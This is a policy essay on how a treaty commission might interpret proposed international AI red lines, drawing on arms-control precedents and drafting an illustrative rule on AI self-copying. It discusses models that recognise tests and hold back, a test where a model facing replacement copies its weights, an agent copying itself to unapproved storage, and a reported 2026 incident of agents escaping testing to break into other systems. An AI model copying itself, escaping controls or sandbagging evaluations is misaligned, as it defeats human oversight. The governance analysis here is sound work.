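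The tests used to measure AI models also change. Suppose a treaty had required special safeguards for any model with a horizon above three hours (180 minutes). OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks but 214 minutes on the January 2026 version, so it would have crossed the threshold without changing. The parties could avoid this by writing one version of the test into the treaty, but the best models would soon complete nearly all its tasks, and it could no longer measure their horizons accurately. If the parties allowed updates to the test instead, whoever made them would also be changing which models needed safeguards.

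METR's long tasks have a further weakness as a legal standard. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and the other times were estimates. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval was so wide that one government could have placed the model below a ten-hour limit and another above it, using the same data. The commission would then be asked to interpret the limit, although the governments disagreed about the measurement.

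### What can happen between two sessions

Treaty bodies meet on schedules that suited slower technologies. The CFE group had to meet at least twice a year, according to *Inspections and Verification*, and the two bilateral commissions had similar minimums. If the AI time horizon doubles every four months, it would become nearly three times as long in the six months between meetings. The OPCW's Conference normally meets once a year, which allows time for three doublings. The BWC's review conferences are about five years apart, which allows time for about fifteen.

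AI models can pass a capability threshold earlier than expected. One example is their ability to reason without writing out intermediate steps, which matters for oversight because developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning. In a study using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median forecast that models could manage tasks of more than seven minutes in this way by 2028, and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their later post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts an OpenAI model released in 2026 at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, because the model had nearly exhausted their test as well. But a commission that had relied on the forecast would have expected to have until 2028 to decide what a seven-minute threshold meant.

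The commission might not even have known that the model had crossed the line. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may have no measurement for some time after a model's release and may skip some models entirely. By early December 2026, OpenAI's newest model was already GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's weekly commentary, *AI #197*.

Some people in the field think a disaster could happen between two sessions. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. The magazine calls such short timescales an outlier, even among people who worry most about extreme risks. If Christiano is right, a body that meets twice a year could not help much, and neither could most other international agreements.

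If a new capability clearly falls under an existing ban, the parties need to detect it and respond, and how quickly they can define terms doesn't matter. If the ban is unclear, developers may act on their own reading before the commission meets. American crews did this with the shelters on their missile silos in the 1970s, but the United States could later take the shelters down. A developer that had published a dangerous model could not recall the copies, so a correct interpretation seven months later would protect only against the next release. For irreversible acts like this, how quickly a commission can define a term matters less than what its emergency procedures forbid the parties to do while they wait.

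## Which questions about AI red lines could a commission answer?

A commission can only clarify a text that governments have already adopted, and as of early December 2026 they had not adopted any international AI red lines. Scientists and campaigners had proposed some, though, and the wording of their proposals gives a fair idea of the disputes to expect. Some would closely resemble the arguments over radars, chemicals and germ laboratories. Others would be harder to settle, because software is easy to copy and change, nobody can measure an AI system's abilities directly, and private companies hold most of the evidence.

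### What scientists and campaigners have proposed

The most specific list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, among the participants in the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

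| Subject | What no AI system should do | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve", "explicit" |
| Power | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially", "violate" |
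| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross another line | "consistently" |

The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a system that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. In the 1990s talks on missile defences, the United States wanted to count only abilities that tests had demonstrated, while Russia wanted to count any ability a system had. Governments that adopted the IDAIS wording would be choosing the Russian approach, and would need a way to find out what a system could do but had not done.

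The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples of red lines. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes uses that are banned for people, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, from behaviours that the system must never engage in, even if a user asks. Bans on uses will often depend on somebody's purpose, but drafters can describe many behaviours as events, as American and Soviet negotiators did with radars and interceptors.

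Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, with the support of more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people. The call urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not list them. One critic objected that the central question was what the lines were. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser, replied that the call was intentionally broad and that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to come from a dedicated negotiation. He is right that a campaign cannot negotiate a treaty, but the negotiators would have to settle the wording before they signed. Otherwise, they would leave an AI commission with the kind of disagreement over definitions that an arms control commission could not settle in the 1970s, when the dispute was over "heavy" missiles.

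Governments were still far from the campaign's target a month before the deadline. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed a summit statement in Delhi in February 2026 that listed only voluntary measures, and that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". In September, 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The day after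 the call was launched, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The Paris Call of 9 November went further in that companies signed it too. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and better warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control. By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A UN-backed summit in Barbados ended on 23 November by appealing to states to start discussing a framework. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte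 der Menschheit* describes this appeal as a political call, not an agreement. On 1 December, European ministers were still asking for someone to launch a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of why red lines are hard to word. The Future Society, a non-profit that helped to launch the Global Call, published it after bringing 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London in December 2025. The difficulties the experts raised fall into four kinds of dispute: what a term covers, how to measure a threshold, whether a test is a breach, and what a developer intended.

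### What does a term cover?

A ban on copying raises the question of what counts as a copy. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. A system might send only some of its weights to another computer, or alter them on the way. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention dealt with similar doubts by agreeing that its ban covers "artificially created or altered" organisms and their components. An AI commission could just as easily agree that altered and partial copies count.

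A commission would have more trouble with a new model that behaves like the old one but shares none of its weights. When the Soviet Union moved tanks to its navy, each still weighed more than 16.5 tonnes, so other governments could identify it as a tank regardless of who owned it. Software has no such fixed feature. IDAIS treats the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as copying, which covers the new model but makes the definition depend on measuring abilities.

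"Power-seeking" is harder still to define. The OECD post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, tentatively defines it as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a faster database at its user's request could meet that definition. The post also suggests a more promising method, in which governments first agree on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. A commission could do this case by case over many years.

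The method depends on governments agreeing about the clear cases, and they don't always agree. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, and the talks needed every member's consent. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the delegates gave themselves two more years and did not settle whether the rules would be binding. A better definition of "human control" would not have changed the three opposing governments' minds about binding rules.

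Some experts at the London session preferred to apply the existing treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to AI through interpretation, including by courts. This would avoid a new negotiation, but those treaties bind states. An AI system is not a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so it cannot "violate" it, despite the wording of the IDAIS line. A state might violate it by letting a company's model help people make biological weapons, since the convention bars states from helping others acquire such weapons and requires them to prevent prohibited work on their territory. How much a government must do about a publicly available model is a question of interpretation, which the review conference due in 2027 could take up without amending the convention.

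### How should the parties measure a threshold?

The experts in London saw no obvious place to draw several of the lines. They could not say how much influence makes manipulation "material". They also noted that companies already use AI to improve AI, a continuous process in which any cut-off will look arbitrary. Limits on computing power become less effective as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less of it.

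Scientists can describe the risk from an AI system, but governments have to set the threshold, as with the OPCW's limits for dilute chemicals. The Future Society recommends uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with an AI system's help, and how well the system does it alone. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure unaided and 16 out of 100 complete it with a model's help, the estimated increase is six percentage points, but the commission would still have to decide whether that is "substantial".

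The comparison with chemicals fails on measurement, because a chemist can measure a concentration directly, whereas evaluators infer an AI system's abilities from how it performs on tests. If a system fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have set the task badly, or the system may have recognised the test and held back. Bengio told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that leading models can deceive people and can tell when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Russia suspected that American interceptors could do more than their trials had shown, but the interceptors could not adjust their own performance.

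A good test can prove that a system is over a limit more easily than that it is under it. A commission could still agree on which test and version to use and how many attempts to allow, much as the New START delegations agreed on how to measure a warhead cover. The test result would settle how the parties must treat the system, but it could be wrong about what the system can do.

Governments could avoid some of this by making developers prove that their systems are safe, as IDAIS recommends. The OECD post accepts that principle, but on whether developers of today's large language models could meet it, the post concludes that "probably they cannot". If that is right, a commission that applied the standard strictly would prohibit most current systems, and it should not make so large a decision as a matter of interpretation.

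### Is a test a breach?

The American government could not tell from the tracking alone whether the Soviet SA-5 radar was being used to measure missiles for the test range or to practise defending against them. AI developers' tests will often be ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether a model would copy itself, researchers have to give it the chance, and the most informative result is that it does. If a ban had no exception for such tests, developers could comply only by not running them.

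A commission could write an exception, but other governments would find it hard to check whether a country was keeping to it. American satellites and radars could watch a Soviet missile range from outside, but a data centre running a dangerous test looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

The SA-5 is also a poor comparison for a test that goes wrong, because a radar stays on its test range, while a model that escapes is a complete working system that can be copied without limit. A laboratory that breeds vaccine-resistant anthrax is a closer comparison. But the parties to the BWC have never agreed on how much of that work counts as protective, so an AI commission could not adopt a rule from them.

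### What did the developer intend?

When the Soviet Union claimed that its radar near Krasnoyarsk was for tracking spacecraft, American officials compared the claim with the radar's position and the angle of its antenna. A commission could do the same for AI. If a company said it had given an agent access to its model's weights only so the agent could repair servers, the commission could ask whether the agent's permissions were wider than repairs required.

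The Americans could see the Krasnoyarsk radar themselves, but a company's permissions, training records and internal messages are visible only if the company shows them. The experts in London expected firms to cite trade secrecy. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that even the European Union waited three months for access. President Macron argued at the United Nations that countries should be able to audit models themselves and not depend on "a handful of private actors", Xinhua reported.

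Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. The developers who signed the Paris Call also promised to make it easier for qualified outsiders to evaluate their models. If they keep that promise, a commission would have much better information than American officials had in 1983, although it would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

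The other difficulty with intention has no real precedent in arms control. An agent may copy itself during a job when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to. Judged by the developer's intention, a serious event would then look innocent. The IDAIS line avoids this by depending on whether a human approved the copying. Approval is easier to establish than intention because it can leave a record, but it is also easier to fake. The experts in London warned that people might approve an AI system's decisions without reviewing them, and that companies and governments might claim that such superficial oversight was enough.

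### A draft agreed statement on self-copying

Copying makes a good worked example because, as the OECD post points out, it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Suppose that a treaty requires each party to ensure that no AI system under its jurisdiction "copies itself without human approval". This is narrower than the IDAIS line because it bans the act of copying rather than the ability to copy, and it leaves out self-improvement. It also drops the words "and assistance", which, read literally, would forbid an agent to make an approved backup without a person's help.

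The draft below follows the pattern of the 1978 definition of "tested in an ABM mode", with a purpose, criteria, exclusions and reserved questions. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> **Illustration: agreed statement on "copies itself without human approval"**
>
> 1. *Purpose.* The ban exists so that people can find and stop every copy of an AI system. The parties will apply the paragraphs below to serve that purpose.
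>
> 2. *Copying.* A system copies itself if it places its own weights on a computer or storage device that did not already hold them. Altered weights count, and so do parts that together are enough to run the system. This applies even if nobody runs the copy or the system uses another AI system to make it.
>
> 3. *Approval.* A copy has human approval if a named person with authority over the system agreed in writing, before the copying began, to its destination and to the number of copies. Neither an instruction to complete a task nor permission to test whether the system copies itself is approval of a copy.
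>
> 4. *Exclusions.* The ban does not apply to (a) copying during a test, if the developer recorded the plan beforehand, the test network had no working connection to outside computers, and the developer deleted the copies within 30 days; or (b) copying by ordinary server software that the system does not direct.
>
> 5. *Reserved questions.* The parties will discuss in the commission how the ban applies to (a) a system that trains another system to match its abilities without copying its weights, and (b) an agent that moves its instructions and memory, but not its weights, to another computer.

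Exclusion (b) exists because companies routinely run the same model on many servers and add more when demand rises. The software that does this is much like any other server-management program, and the model plays no part in the decision. The 1978 text made a similar allowance for radars when a missile merely crossed their field of view.

### An approved laboratory test

Suppose researchers place a model on a sealed network, leave the password for a second computer where the model can find it, and tell the model it will be replaced the next day. The model copies its weights to the second computer. Nobody approved the copy, because the test was meant to show whether the model would make one without approval. But the researchers had recorded their plan beforehand, and they delete the copy a week later. The draft clearly permits this, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require knowing what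 the researchers hoped to find.

Now suppose an engineer later discovers a forgotten connection through which the network received software updates, though the model never used it. The copying was still a breach, because paragraph 4 requires a network with no working connection, whatever the researchers believed. This strict rule could tempt companies to hide such mistakes. But if the draft excused an honest belief that the network was sealed, every escape would lead to an argument about what the developer had believed. Strictness is tolerable if the parties can admit small breaches without a scandal, as the Soviet Union did in 1976 when it reported that it was late in dismantling 41 launchers.

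### A routine backup

A company's AI agent maintains the company's servers and copies their disks to a second building every night. One of the disks holds the agent's own weights. The draft permits this backup if a manager has signed an approval that names the second building and allows one copy a night.

One night the storage in the second building is full, so the agent rents space from another firm and finishes the job there. Under the draft, the agent has copied itself without approval, because the manager never agreed to that destination and an instruction to keep the backups running does not count as approval. This result fits the purpose in paragraph 1, even though a conscientious technician might have done the same thing, because a manager who later tried to delete every copy would not know about that one.

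The draft does not resolve the case of a manager who approves whatever the agent asks for. A manager who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may still supply the name, destination and number that paragraph 3 requires. The commission could limit how many approvals one person may give in a day, but a company could then spread them among more people who read just as little. It could instead require approval to be "informed", but that would bring back arguments about what was in somebody's mind.

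### An agent outside its test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to reports OpenAI and METR published in August. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) links the attack to the call that 22 leaders signed in September. The leaders named no company and did not mention copying. They wrote only of systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

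Breaking into another company's computers is not copying, so the attack alone would not breach the draft. It would come closer to breaching the separate IDAIS red line on cyberattacks, though the parties might dispute whether the harm was "serious". Whether the agents broke the ban on copying depends on what they placed on computers outside the test.

If an agent copied its weights to Hugging Face's computers, the draft covers the copy. Nobody had approved it, and the exclusion for tests would not apply because the network was evidently connected to the outside. If the agents only sent commands to Hugging Face's computers while their weights stayed on OpenAI's, they did not copy themselves.

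The draft leaves a third possibility open as reserved question (b). Many agents consist of a fairly small program, with its instructions and a record of its work, which sends requests to a model running somewhere else. An agent could install that program on a computer it had broken into and keep working from there without moving its weights. The argument against calling this a copy is that the developer can stop the agent by cutting off access to the model. However, the same program might work with another company's model, so cutting off the first might not stop the agent. This argument for calling it a copy seems stronger in light of paragraph 1, but a government whose companies sell such agents would probably prefer the argument against.

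Even an agreed answer would not establish whether the United States had kept the treaty. The imagined article binds governments, so the other parties would have to judge whether the US government had done enough to stop its companies' systems from copying themselves. They would also need to know where the weights had gone, and OpenAI and Hugging Face would own the server logs that could show this.

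## How would a commission for AI red lines have to be designed?

If governments banned AI systems from copying themselves, somebody would have to adopt a text like the draft agreed statement, revise it as systems changed and decide the cases it left open. Anyone designing a commission for this work would repeatedly face a trade-off between requiring every party's agreement and letting a majority decide. Requiring everyone's agreement gives an interpretation full legal weight but lets a single government block it. Majority decisions come sooner, but the governments that lose can deny that the interpretation binds them, as Russia and Iran did over sedating aerosols.

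Three published proposals address parts of the problem. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The treaty would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten review earlier proposals and recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty.

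### Members and votes

Scher and colleagues want every country to join their draft agreement, but they give control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They argue that an agreement adapts faster when fewer governments have to approve each change. The council could invite other countries to join its debates, but not to vote. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a party. The draft's commentary suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

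Other countries might resent this. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained in 1991 when the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute about a treaty they had all signed. Legally, a reading that two of 100 parties adopt would bind the other 98 only if the treaty had already given the council that power. The treaty should therefore specify who may interpret it, by what vote, and with what effect on states that disagree. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such clause for readings of Article II, so the legal force of the 2021 aerosol decision is still open to argument.

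Including the clause would move the trade-off to an earlier stage, because a government that fears being outvoted on the meaning of "human approval" could refuse to ratify or insist on an easy right to withdraw. The whaling convention keeps such governments in by exempting those that object to a binding change. That would work badly for AI, because the government most likely to object to a stricter reading is the one whose companies would have to change what they do.

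An AI commission would do better to use different voting rules for different decisions, as OPCW members do. They can add a chemical to a schedule by a two-thirds vote, but a single vote against can block an amendment to Article II. The commission could similarly require consensus on what a prohibition means and a qualified majority on how to test for a breach. With 30 parties and a threshold of two-thirds of all members, 20 governments could replace an outdated test even if the other ten objected.

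A vote on the choice of test may also decide whether a particular model is over the line, so the losing side would feel that it had been outvoted on the prohibition itself. The treaty could require the 20 votes to include both the United States and China. This would give two countries a veto, which is still better than giving one to all 30.

### Adjusting the measure but not the ban

New START allowed its two delegations to change the treaty's Protocol as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". That distinction is harder to apply to AI, as limits on training show. Many proposals restrict how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous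 level each year. Two years after a limit is set, a developer could therefore stay within it while training a model that would originally have needed nine times the permitted computation. A commission would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the ban equally strict.

If the commission lowered the training threshold, a run that a company had planned just under the old limit would become unlawful. The treaty could reduce this problem by setting out in advance how far the commission may lower the threshold. For example, it might allow cuts of up to two-thirds a year to offset measured gains in efficiency, and require an amendment for anything larger.

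The European Union's AI Act already delegates a decision of this kind. It treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and the European Commission can adjust the figure. Scholefield and colleagues name the Commission's AI Office as the body responsible. They also describe a US executive order and a Californian bill that delegated the same task, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025 and the governor vetoed the bill. Among the treaty proposals they review, Miotti and Wasil's would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

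| Text | Training threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the developer | European Commission |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | The developer must report | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | The bill's safety rules apply | Government Operations Agency |
| Treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | The treaty's restrictions apply | The parties, at least yearly |
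| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Training is prohibited | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, so the parties would have much to settle before they could delegate anything. The EU's case is also easier than a treaty's would be, because crossing the EU threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban, and EU members already share a legislature and a court that can rule on a disputed change.

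Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could safely test. Under Article II of their draft, the parties will therefore presume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can then count operations instead of arguing about motives.

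This device would not help with every red line, since a model trained well below the limit might still copy itself. The draft also lets the technical body's work "elaborate" and modify the list of dangerous activities, which could extend the ban as well as explain it. The two vetoes guard against abuse by officials, but the other parties would have no vote on what they had to prohibit.

### Decisions that cannot wait

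The same draft would let the head of the technical body immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Suppose a new training method makes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP too high and the head cuts it to 10²³. If either the United States or China withholds approval, the old limit returns after 30 days, and a company that had planned a run at 5 × 10²³ FLOP could then go ahead.

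Article III leaves it unclear whether the two governments could act even sooner. One clause gives each a veto over the technical body's decisions, while another keeps an urgent change in effect for 30 days. Negotiators should fix this before signature. Otherwise, Washington and Beijing might not discover that they read the article differently until the first emergency.

A rule that lapses unless renewed forces governments to look at it again, but they may fail to renew it, as happened with New START's yearly exchange of launch data once the delegations stopped meeting. A commission could reduce this danger by, for example, having interpretations that allow a risky activity expire after a year, while those that forbid one stay in force until the parties replace them. This would be safer when a mistake can't be undone, such as publishing a dangerous model. But it would also let one government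 keep a needless restriction in force by refusing to discuss it, so the parties would need to be able to lift such a restriction by vote.

An interim ruling could pause a project without interpreting the disputed rule. Under the plan that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, the safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable, which would give a commission time to decide what the rule meant. But the evidence for that judgment may be weak. The paper reports that Britain's own institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Because an institute that waited for certainty would never order a pause, it would have to act on weaker evidence and would stop some harmless projects at great expense. Limiting each pause to a short period and requiring a written explanation would keep this power tolerable.

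### Who has to speak up about a new kind of system?

New START let either party raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in its commission, but Russia could keep developing its nuclear-powered underwater drone while the two sides talked. For AI, a government should have to report, before release, any system its companies are building that might reasonably fall under a ban but doesn't clearly do so.

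Scher and colleagues go further and would require governments to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it began and to provide the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. This list works in the opposite way to the OPCW's schedules, because a technique is prohibited until the technical body adds it.

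With an approved list, the developer that wants an answer has to wait for it, so it has a strong reason to supply evidence quickly. In the CFE dispute over naval tanks, by contrast, the Soviet Union kept its tanks for as long as the 22 signatories argued. But a slow commission would hold up useful research along with dangerous research. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

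### Scientists, companies and the public

There is a strong case for giving an AI commission a scientific board like the OPCW's, because somebody has to judge whether a test still measures what the parties meant it to measure. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. But good advice doesn't guarantee a decision, as the long delay over dilute chemicals showed. The commission should therefore have a deadline for answering its scientists, even if the answer is no, much as the OPCW's Executive Council has one for proposed changes to the schedules.

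Access is a newer problem, because companies hold most of the evidence about AI systems. Developers and outside evaluators should therefore be able to submit evidence and answer questions, but they should not be in the room when governments decide. Companies will worry about exposing secrets. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, log each visit and forbid them to take storage devices away. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a trade-off between security and transparency, since the monitoring that reassures one government may expose another's sensitive information.

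The discussions can stay private, since privacy seems to have helped American and Soviet delegates speak candidly. But the commission should publish the resulting definitions, because a company can't comply with an interpretation it hasn't seen. Under New START, the talks were confidential and the agreements were public. Publication does help people who want to design around a rule, and some test questions would be dangerous to publish. The commission could publish the rule and the type of test while keeping the questions secret.

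Publication would matter even more if AI agents followed treaties, since an agent needs a definition of a treaty's terms before it can refuse an instruction that violates them. *Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to settle what the terms mean. Agents could interpret treaties themselves under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or states could write special rules of interpretation into treaties and create arbitrators or other adjudicators to apply them.

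The first method would be fast, but an American agent and a Chinese agent might read the same vague word differently, and each government could then claim that its agent had complied. A commission's reading would give both agents the same text to follow, but a government that voted against the reading might still refuse to install it. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, but private companies build most of the systems that worry people who want red lines.

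### What existed in late 2026

The nearest thing to a bilateral AI commission is the dialogue that the United States and China announced after a summit in Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. In both, the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which gives it no power to interpret or decide anything. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

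The next exchange was due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Trump said afterwards that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

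The most concrete result was an understanding about military AI, and it already needs interpreting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an AI system chose a single target for a drone, the first version would require a person's involvement, while the second might not. Neither version specifies whether that person must approve the decision or only watch. The Chinese news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader still and refers only to keeping AI "under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that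 neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess evidence, and its founding resolution requires their reports to be "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. The panel could eventually advise a commission the way the OPCW's scientists advise its members. But neither body can say what a treaty term means, and neither has an AI red lines treaty to apply.

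### Should governments bother with a commission?

A sceptic can fairly say that a commission would have nothing to interpret, no evidence that both sides would trust, and members who benefit from vague rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both governments wary of any rule that might slow them down.

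It is too early to set up a commission without a treaty, but governments should include one in the treaty when they write it. The CFE signatories needed their group early and had it at work within days of signing. The incident channel also gives the United States and China useful practice in agreeing on definitions, because they have to agree on what an "incident" is before they can report one.

Experts quoted by VOA already differ on which AI incidents would call for a report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects a report to be due when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website and damaged nothing would meet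 Triolo's test but not Chan's. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public statements still did not establish who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials could settle these points without either country giving up a model.

The objection about evidence applies more strongly to compliance findings than to definitions. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on what the SA-5 radar had been doing, but they agreed on what would count as a test from then on. China and the United States could likewise define self-copying without first agreeing on what happened in any particular laboratory. They would need shared evidence later, when one accused the other, and they could at least use the definition to work out which records to ask for.

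The hardest objection to answer is that some governments benefit from ambiguity. Vague rules sometimes hurt both sides, as the dispute over American silo shelters showed. A government that cannot tell whether its own companies or its rival's will be the first to build a new system also has reason to want a clear rule for both. But a government that knows it gains from a vague term will use a consensus rule to keep the term vague, however skilled the commission is technically. The remedy is to forbid the disputed activity until the commission has answered, so that a government loses by delaying. The country with the most to lose from such a rule would probably be the one in the lead, and without its signature the treaty would have little effect.
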